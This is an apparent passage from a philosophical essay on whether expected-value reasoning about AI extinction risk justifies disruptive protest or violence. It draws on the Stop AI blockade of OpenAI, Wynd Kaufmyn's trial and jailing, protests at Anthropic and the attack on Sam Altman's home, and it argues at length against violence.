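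### From public opinion to extinction

Even a perfect study of public opinion would leave most of the expected-value calculation unresolved. For a blockade to avert extinction, it has to change public opinion, that change has to affect policy, and the policy has to change what happens when someone builds a dangerous system. The effect could reverse at any step. For example, a law might slow a careful company and let a careless one overtake it. An organiser at PauseAI US told Transformer that AI must not become a partisan issue as climate change has, but a protest that pleased one party could make it partisan.

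A blockade would *cause* extinction if, for example, it turned just enough people against a ban that governments would otherwise have adopted and that would have saved humanity. This is more likely if the campaign was going to win anyway, because an unpopular tactic can do more damage when the vote is close than when the cause is hopeless.

Suppose a protester is 70% confident that her blockade will increase support for a ban, 70% confident that more support will make a good law more likely, and 70% confident that the law will reduce the risk of extinction. Suppose also that the three steps are independent, and that if she is wrong about one, its effect is equally large in the opposite direction. Her blockade helps overall if all three steps go as she hopes, or if exactly two go wrong, since two reversals cancel. The probability that it helps is therefore only 53%, even though she is 70%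 confident of each step.

### Why the sign matters more when the stakes are vast

Astronomical stakes multiply the harm of a protest that backfires as well as the benefit of one that helps. Suppose the chances of averting and causing extinction are 3 and 2 in a billion, in one order or the other:

| Chance of averting | Chance of causing | Counting 8 billion present lives | Counting 10¹⁶ lives |
|---|---|---|---|
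| 3 in a billion | 2 in a billion | 8 saved | 10 million saved |
| 2 in a billion | 3 in a billion | 8 lost | 10 million lost |

Counting future lives makes both totals more than a million times larger without showing which row the protester is in.

Now suppose she knows the two chances of averting extinction but not which goes with which choice. If she counts 10¹⁶ lives, the calculation favours killing a thousand people once she is more than 50.005% confident that doing so gives the larger chance. For the blockade, which is expected to cause 0.01 deaths, she needs barely more than 50% confidence. If she counts only present lives, she needs 50.06% confidence to favour the blockade, but even certainty would not justify the thousand deaths.

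At her 53%, the blockade has an expected value of about 640,000 lives. If she could learn for certain from a study whether blockades increase support for a ban, and went ahead only if they did, the expected value would rise to about 1.1 million lives, even if the two later steps remained as uncertain as before. An activist who accepts astronomical stakes therefore has a strong reason to want someone to measure the effect of AI protests before she acts, unless there is too little time to wait for the results.

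### Cluelessness and cancelling

However, she made up the three 70% figures, and 60% or 45% might have seemed just as reasonable. If she has no good reason to think the net effect of her act is positive, or to think it is negative, philosophers call her position cluelessness.

A popular response is that the tiny chances on each side cancel out, so she should ignore them and consider only the ordinary costs and benefits. Balfour's Pascal tried this reply with his story about pale blue packaging, and it is reasonable when the possibilities are symmetrical. For example, stepping off the kerb with your left foot might delay a driver, change whom he meets and lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might stepping off with your right, and you have no reason to think either is more likely to do so.

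Blockades are different because the reasons on each side are of different kinds. A blockade may help by attracting attention and do harm by annoying people. There is no reason to think that a 13% rise in the number of people who call the environment a top problem exactly offsets a 5% fall in the number of environmentalists, so evidence can break the tie. Someone who began with no view and then learned that peaceful rallies win votes and riots lose them would have some reason to expect a rally to help its cause.

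To check whether a protester really thinks a blockade is as likely to help as to backfire, suppose a donor promises to pay for one life-saving operation if it goes ahead. If the two chances cancelled exactly, the operation would settle the matter in the blockade's favour, since it is worth far more than the expected harm of a hundredth of a life. Most people who are torn about the blockade would still be torn, so they don't believe the chances are equal. They have no idea which is larger, or by how much.

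A range describes that state of mind better than a single number. The protester might say only that the blockade's chance of averting extinction minus its chance of causing it lies between minus one in a billion and plus one in a billion. With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the blockade's expected effect then ranges from 10 million lives lost to 10 million saved, and adding one operation hardly changes either end. Some philosophers hold that she may then choose either way. Others think she should set aside the effects she can't predict and decide by those she can, such as the delayed ambulance and the people stuck outside their office. Strict expected value theory requires a single number, and if she guesses one, her guess determines whether the blockade seems justified.

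Choosing between tactics is easier than deciding whether to protest at all. Someone who has already concluded that a ban would reduce the risk of extinction only needs to know whether a march, a blockade or an attack is most likely to win one, and studies of public reaction are directly relevant to that. They give her good reason to prefer a march to an attack. The choice between a march and a blockade depends on whether her cause needs attention or support more.

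## Blockades, a trial and attacks: how the argument has been used and answered

Guido Reichstadter, who thought the cause needed attention, locked a steel chain through the front door handles of OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on 22 February 2025, several months before his hunger strike outside Anthropic. He and other members of Stop AI then sat down in front of the doors. The offices were closed that Saturday, according to KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*, so the blockade can hardly have slowed any research. Reichstadter later said that Stop AI's blockades had won attention around the world.

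According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business*, police told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue protesting if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The protesters refused, so police cited them and cut the chains.

### What the protesters said

Just before he locked the doors, Reichstadter claimed a "right of necessity" to take nonviolent action against an imminent threat to people's lives. Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, said through a bullhorn that OpenAI should not exist if it was trying to build something it admitted could kill everyone. Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher who joined the sit-in, later told reporters that she saw a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years, and asked them to imagine what they would do if they believed that.

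They described a large and imminent danger to people alive now, including Reichstadter's two teenage children. None of them argued from a tiny chance of saving trillions of future people, so their argument differs from the one critics call fanatical. KQED adds that Stop AI's members often cite the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who has put the chance that AI could wipe humanity out at 20%. That figure is only the baseline risk, and the argument leaves out the chance that locking a door would lower it. Kaufmyn said the group had decided to do everything it could, but it would still have to choose what to do on a given day.

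Kaufmyn also had reasons that don't depend on extinction. In a jail interview for Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, she talked about surveillance, lost jobs, suicides and the use of AI in the war in Gaza, as well as the danger that AI might kill everyone. If a blockade slightly reduced harms like these, it could be worthwhile even if it had no chance of preventing extinction, but she would still need some evidence that it reduced them.

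The political scientist Markus Holdo (2026), in *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?*, defends Kaufmyn without estimating any risk. He cites Hannah Arendt and Jürgen Habermas for the view that challenging authority, sometimes by breaking the law, helps sustain democracy. He also cites Clarissa Hayward's argument that disruption forces people to confront what they would prefer not to know. This defence suits a blockade better than the expected-value argument does, because a protest meant to start a public argument can succeed without saving humanity. But supporters of any cause can use it, including people who want to shut down a vaccine factory, so it can't justify much more than a modest disruption.

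### The conviction

The three defendants admitted that they had obstructed OpenAI's business and said they were going to trial to draw attention to their cause, but Kaufmyn stood trial without the other two. Kirchner missed a court hearing in November 2025, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest. Stop AI then said that Kirchner had assaulted another member and that it feared he might get a weapon and attack AI company employees with it. Kirchner has said he is no longer part of the group. Reichstadter was still awaiting trial when he went back to jail in December 2025 for allegedly violating an order to stay away from OpenAI. He was free by the time Kaufmyn's trial opened in 2026 and spoke at her press conference, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*.

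The jury convicted Kaufmyn of four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. Her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, said that Judge Michael Begert then dismissed the first on free speech grounds, which would leave three convictions.

The judge sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail, but she had to serve only seven because each day in custody counts as two. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that the judge also imposed fines, which she could work off with 128 hours of community service, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. Mishaan planned to challenge that order. Kaufmyn began her sentence on 14 August 2026. IBTimes UK's *Regain Your Humanity* (2026) describes her as the first person believed to have gone to jail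 for protesting against AI.

Kaufmyn's jailing drew more publicity than the trial. About 20 supporters came to the press conference on the morning the trial opened, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet there. After she went to jail, journalists in Britain and Israel wrote about her. This somewhat supports Reichstadter's belief that blockades attract attention, although the jailing seems to have attracted more than the blockade itself.

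### Did the jury consider necessity?

Necessity is a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent something worse. A hiker caught in a blizzard can use it after breaking into an empty cabin, for example. California's standard jury instruction requires the defendant to prove that each of the following is more likely than not:

- she acted in an emergency, to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else;
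- she had no adequate legal alternative;
- her act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided;
- she believed the act was necessary to prevent the harm, and a reasonable person would have believed so too;
- she had not substantially contributed to the emergency.

A judge who finds too little evidence for any one of these can keep the defence from the jury altogether.

It is unclear whether Begert did so. On the day the trial opened, Kaufmyn said that Mishaan would argue necessity, but she didn't yet know whether the judge would allow it. She expected the trial to last about ten days if he did, and less otherwise. She also hoped to call Sam Altman as a witness, although a court had quashed an earlier subpoena. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, testified for the defence. The Israeli news site ynet, in *הראשונה בעולם* (2026), reports that the jurors were not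 persuaded that fear of AI justified breaking the law, which suggests that they heard the argument in some form. But a judge can let jurors hear why a defendant acted without letting them acquit her on that ground. Neither the district attorney's announcement nor Gazetteer SF's report on the sentence mentions a necessity instruction.

Stop AI had predicted that the trial would be the first time a jury considered the threat of extinction from AI. The verdict doesn't show what the jurors thought about that threat, because they could have believed all of Russell's testimony and still have had to convict.

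Even with the instruction, Kaufmyn would probably have lost. An emergency usually means a danger that will strike before anyone can get help, and extinction within one to three years doesn't easily fit that definition, especially when the blocked offices were closed for the weekend. She also could have protested legally on the sidewalk a few feet away. After her sentencing, she described another legal option when she told reporters that Stop AI was turning its attention to the legislators in City Hall because they needed to stop the companies. She might reply that lawful protest hadn't worked, but courts don't usually treat an alternative as inadequate just because it has failed so far.

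Only the rule against creating a greater danger looks easy for a blockade to satisfy. The district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, disputed even that, saying the verdict rejected the idea that protesters may endanger public safety as a means to an end.

The requirement that the act be necessary to prevent the harm brings back the missing probability that the act will work. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court ruled against protesters who had disrupted a tax office in Tucson over American policy in El Salvador. The court held that people who break one law to protest against a different law or policy cannot plead necessity, partly because their act doesn't stop the harm unless somebody else, in that case Congress, changes its mind. The ruling doesn't bind California's state courts, but the reasoning applies to any blockade meant to work through publicity.

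Suppose a defendant could prove that her blockade had a one-in-a-billion chance of saving 8 billion people. In expectation, it would save eight lives and lose a hundredth of one. She would still lose in court, because an act that will almost certainly change nothing isn't necessary to prevent anything. Raising the stakes to 10¹⁶ lives wouldn't help her, because under the necessity test the size of a harm can't make up for a tiny chance of preventing it.

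Courts have a good reason to work this way. If juries could acquit on expected value, they could also acquit someone who sabotaged an AI safety institute because he believed that slowing AI would cost millions of lives by delaying cures. But a failed necessity defence doesn't show that an act was morally wrong. Black students who sat at segregated lunch counters in 1960 also broke trespass laws, and few people now think they were wrong to do it.

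### Anthropic, November 2026

The blockade at Anthropic had a better chance of disrupting something. It took place on Thursday, 19 November 2026, the day the company's shares began trading. *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (Katsuyama, 2026) reports that AI researchers joined members of the public at the protest. Police said they would ticket the four people who blocked the doors. Kaufmyn's case also began with a citation, so the tickets may be less trivial than they sound.

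Four is a small share of the more than 100 people at the rally, who fear that AI could end humanity. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) describes a gap between AI safety advocates' sense of urgency and their openness to drastic measures. On 2 December, the day the article appeared, 22-year-old Elliot Callender was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside the same building. On his sign, he demanded a stop to a "really stupid idea", which has the same initials as recursive self-improvement.

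Some people probably don't fully believe the risks they talk about, which would explain part of the gap. Others who stayed on the sidewalk may fully believe them but doubt that blocking a door would help, and the research on protest gives them decent grounds for that. Still others may think that blocking the door would be unfair to the people inside. A hunger strike avoids that problem because nearly all the harm falls on the striker.

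### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Prosecutors accuse Daniel Moreno-Gama, then 20, of trying to firebomb Altman's home in April 2026. He had a manifesto warning of humanity's "extinction" at the hands of AI, according to Fortune's *Anti-AI sentiment is rising and it's starting to turn violent* (2026). Goldman reports that he had been active on Pause AI's Discord chat server, but that Pause AI and Stop AI both said he had never been a member.

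On 5 May he pleaded not guilty to two counts of attempted murder and nine other state charges, which carry up to life in prison (The Next Web, 2026). His lawyer called the attack a property crime. The defence also says he was having a mental health crisis, while Jenkins maintains that the evidence shows he intended to kill (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*). His plea leaves both his actions and his intent for a court to decide.

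The case is weak evidence that expected-value reasoning leads to violence. The manifesto suggests that its owner feared extinction, but it doesn't show that he multiplied a small probability by a large number of lives, or that such a calculation would have motivated him. Hundreds of published AI researchers have put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5% or more, and hardly any of them have attacked anyone.

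### "If you believed it, you would use violence"

Some critics think those researchers ought to explain why not. They argue that anyone who really believed AI might kill everyone would use violence to stop it. Dossier uses this argument as a reductio, to try to discredit the belief by drawing an appalling conclusion from it. Others use it to accuse believers of insincerity, since they aren't at war with the AI companies. A few people online take it seriously and ask why violence against AI labs should be taboo.

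All of them rely on several premises besides the belief that AI is dangerous:

1. Violence is more likely to avert extinction than to cause it.
2. No less harmful act would do as much good.
3. A person may injure or kill others whenever the expected benefits are greater than the harm.
4. The person doing the calculation can trust it enough to act on it alone.

Someone who rejects any one of these can believe in a 90% risk of extinction and remain peaceful without being insincere or confused. Public health doctors do the same about tobacco, which the World Health Organization estimates kills more than 7 million people a year. Those deaths are far more certain than an AI catastrophe, and everyone knows which companies make the cigarettes. The doctors campaign for taxes and advertising bans instead of burning down factories, and nobody accuses them of doubting the figures.

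The reductio also doesn't show that the belief is false. If a belief and four other premises together imply something monstrous, at least one of the five is false, but it could be any of them. Whether an AI system would escape human control depends on how the system works, not on how badly people might behave if they expected it to escape. Critics who find the conclusion monstrous have much better reason to reject the third premise, which most of them never held.

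### What an attack does to everyone else's chances

The usual reply to the inference is Yudkowsky's point about rivals and chips, that violence wouldn't work. This reply still leaves a tiny chance of success to multiply by 10¹⁶ lives. A stronger version is that violence would damage the cooperation that any realistic solution depends on.

The earlier illustrative figures were a 5% baseline risk and an international ban with a 20% chance of preventing an extinction that would otherwise happen. If an attack made governments less willing to adopt the ban, lowering its chance of adoption from 10% to 9.99%, the attack's chance of causing extinction would be 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.0001, or one in a million. To reduce the overall risk, the attack would need a better than one-in-a-million chance of averting extinction in some other way, which is a thousand times the chance assumed for the blockade. Counting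 future lives doesn't change this, because it multiplies both sides equally.

The 0.01-point drop is invented but plausible. Fortune reports that some people online blamed "AI doomers" in general after the attack on Altman's home. Journalists also questioned two groups that had condemned the attack. A legislator who might have met campaigners the following week had a new reason to cancel. Evidence from other movements mostly suggests that violence loses support compared with peaceful protest, though an attacker might hope to frighten governments into acting.

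This reply is weakest against someone who thinks a ban is hopeless and there is nothing left to lose, but they would have to be extremely sure of that. If they give the ban even a 1 in 1,000 chance of adoption, and the attack cuts that by a tenth, the chance of causing extinction is still one in a million. And if governments will never act, Yudkowsky's point about rivals and chips applies in full, because nothing will stop other companies from carrying on.

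### Lawful and unlawful force

Critics sometimes see a contradiction in rejecting violence while wanting governments to stop AI development. Laws ultimately rest on force, and Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* in 2023 that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to enforce a ban. If that is acceptable, it may seem squeamish to object to a private citizen using force on a smaller scale.

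In his April 2026 essay, Yudkowsky answered that lawful force is predictable and avoidable, while unlawful force is not. Under a ban on training AI systems above a certain size, a company can find out the limit, stay below it and expect the police to leave it alone. An AI researcher who fears attack can't reliably protect herself by changing her behaviour, because one attacker may want her to resign, another may blame her for having worked on AI at all, and a third may confuse her with a colleague. The violence therefore gives her little reason to change what she does, but a strong reason to hide it.

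Predictability also makes cooperation possible. An AI company afraid of losing a race might agree to stop if it knew that its rivals had to stop too, and a treaty with inspections can provide that assurance. An attack on one company gives its rivals an advantage. It would probably also push research into guarded or secret sites, where it would be harder to inspect.

The distinction is a convincing objection to private violence, but it doesn't show that people must always obey the law. Governments sometimes protect the wrong side, and a predictable law can still be a terrible one. The distinction is also a weak objection to a nonviolent blockade. Stop AI's sit-in was illegal, but the protesters announced what they were doing and stayed until the police came. An OpenAI employee who found the doors chained might have made the trip for nothing, but she had no reason to fear for her life.

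### Distrusting the conclusion

Another reply is that someone who concludes he must kill people to save the world should take that conclusion as evidence that he has made a mistake, because many people have reached it before him and nearly all of them were wrong. Pilots similarly learn to trust their instruments over their own senses when flying in cloud, because they can feel certain that the plane is level while it is turning towards the ground.

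Someone who concludes that an attack is justified has to count the harm he could do if he is wrong, as well as the chance that he is wrong. Suppose that one in 1,000 people who reach such a conclusion is right. An attacker who expected to save 10 million lives would divide by 1,000 and still expect to save 10,000, but that calculation assumes that the other 999 merely fail. Some of them will make extinction more likely, and the same astronomical stakes multiply the harm they do. If people never acted on such conclusions, they would lose the one good case but prevent the 999 bad ones, so a person who can't tell which group he is in has good reason to follow that rule.

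The case for a rule grows stronger as more people become able to act alone. If 1,000 people consider violence, and each independently has only a 1% chance of wrongly deciding that it is justified, the chance that at least one of them does so is 99.996%. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. The other 990 or so may judge correctly, but one person's mistake is enough to cause harm. A ban on AI development is much less exposed to this problem because many people must agree to it before it takes effect.

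The rule covers only conclusions that call for serious harm to others, so a person who follows it can still march, lobby, resign from his job or go on hunger strike. This answers a sceptic who objects that someone who distrusts every alarming conclusion would also do nothing in a real emergency.

### Rights and proportionality

These replies leave open whether it would be wrong to kill an AI researcher if the calculation did come out in favour, though most people think it would be. The familiar example is a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor and distributing his organs. The surgeon may not do it, even though more people would live. Deontological views hold that some acts are wrong even when they would produce a better outcome, and these prohibitions are called constraints.

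An activist might argue that AI researchers are not like the visitor, because they are part of the threat. David Krueger, who founded an AI safety nonprofit, told the crowd at Kaufmyn's press conference that the companies had in effect put a gun to everyone's head, though he called only for nonviolent action. People may use force against someone who is pointing a gun at them, so the comparison, taken literally, justifies more than Krueger or Stop AI would accept.

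But self-defence requires that force be necessary to stop the threat and proportionate to it, and usually that the threat be imminent. Shooting a gunman stops him, whereas injuring one of several thousand researchers leaves the danger almost unchanged. She may not intend to hurt anyone, and may even work on safety. Reducing a threat by one in a billion is a poor reason to treat her as an attacker.

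Constraints also explain how a person can accept the formal arguments for fanaticism, which are only about how to rank prospects, and still refuse to act violently. The surgeon can agree that five survivors are better than one and still refuse to kill the visitor, and a fanatic can refuse to attack AI researchers for the same reason.

### How much has to be at stake?

But few people think constraints hold whatever the consequences. Many would say that somebody should kill one innocent person if that were certain to save humanity and nothing else could. Robert Nozick, who built a political philosophy on individual rights, left open whether those rights may be violated to avoid what he called "catastrophic moral horror". According to threshold deontology, a constraint holds until enough is at stake, and then the right act depends on the consequences.

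Extinction is about as much as could be at stake, so threshold deontology may give the calculation back its full force, depending on what the threshold measures. Suppose the threshold is 1,000 lives, and an act would kill one innocent person but have a one-in-a-billion chance of averting extinction and no chance of causing it.

| When the constraint gives way | 8 billion lives at stake | 10¹⁶ lives at stake |
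|---|---|---|
| More than 1,000 lives are in danger | permitted | permitted |
| The act saves more than 1,000 lives in expectation | forbidden (saves 8) | permitted (saves 10 million) |
| The act will probably save more than 1,000 lives | forbidden | forbidden |

The version in the first row fails because it would suspend everybody's rights for as long as humanity was in danger, even when an act had no real prospect of helping. Balfour's stranger in the pub could use it to justify murder.

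Measuring expected lives is more reasonable, but it makes the astronomical numbers relevant again. To forbid the killing when 10¹⁶ lives are at stake, the threshold would have to be at least 10 million. That would also forbid killing one person to save 9 million for certain, and anyone who accepts that has little use for a threshold. With Bostrom's 10⁵² lives at stake, the expected number saved would far exceed even that threshold.

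The version in the last row allows a constraint to give way only when the act will probably prevent the catastrophe. This matches the examples that make thresholds attractive, in which the killing always works. It also gives Yudkowsky's futility argument the force it lacked against a pure expected-value calculation, because a critic only has to show that the attack will probably fail. The spare chips and rival researchers are enough to show that.

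This version has problems too. The legal philosopher Larry Alexander has objected that thresholds are arbitrary, since they could forbid sacrificing a person to save 999 others but allow it to save 1,000. Requiring success to be probable adds a second arbitrary line. It would be odd if a 51% chance of saving humanity could justify a killing but a 49% chance could not. A defender might prefer a gradual scale, on which worse acts need better odds, but any plausible scale would still put one in a billion far too low for a killing.

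A deluded attacker may also be sure that his plan will work, so the threshold has to depend on the evidence rather than his beliefs. California's jury instruction addresses the same problem by having jurors consider what a reasonable person would have thought.

A blockade mostly avoids these difficulties. Its 1 in 100 chance of causing a death is a side effect that the protesters don't want and can reduce, such as by letting ambulances through. A constraint strict enough to forbid every such risk would also forbid driving to work. The people stuck outside their office have a complaint, but only about a lost morning, and protesters can answer it with ordinary reasons such as the importance of the issue and the chance of being heard.

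People who defend constraints should apply them to AI companies as well. If expecting great benefits does not entitle an activist to put others in mortal danger without their consent, it is hard to see why it would entitle a company to do so. Holdo quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who found it farcical that Kaufmyn went to jail for a nonviolent protest while AI executives who say their products might cause extinction did not. A company could reply that it only creates a risk, as airlines and drug makers do, and that elected governments allow it to operate. That reply is fair for small, closely regulated risks, but much weaker for a risk that the company's own staff put at 10% or more.
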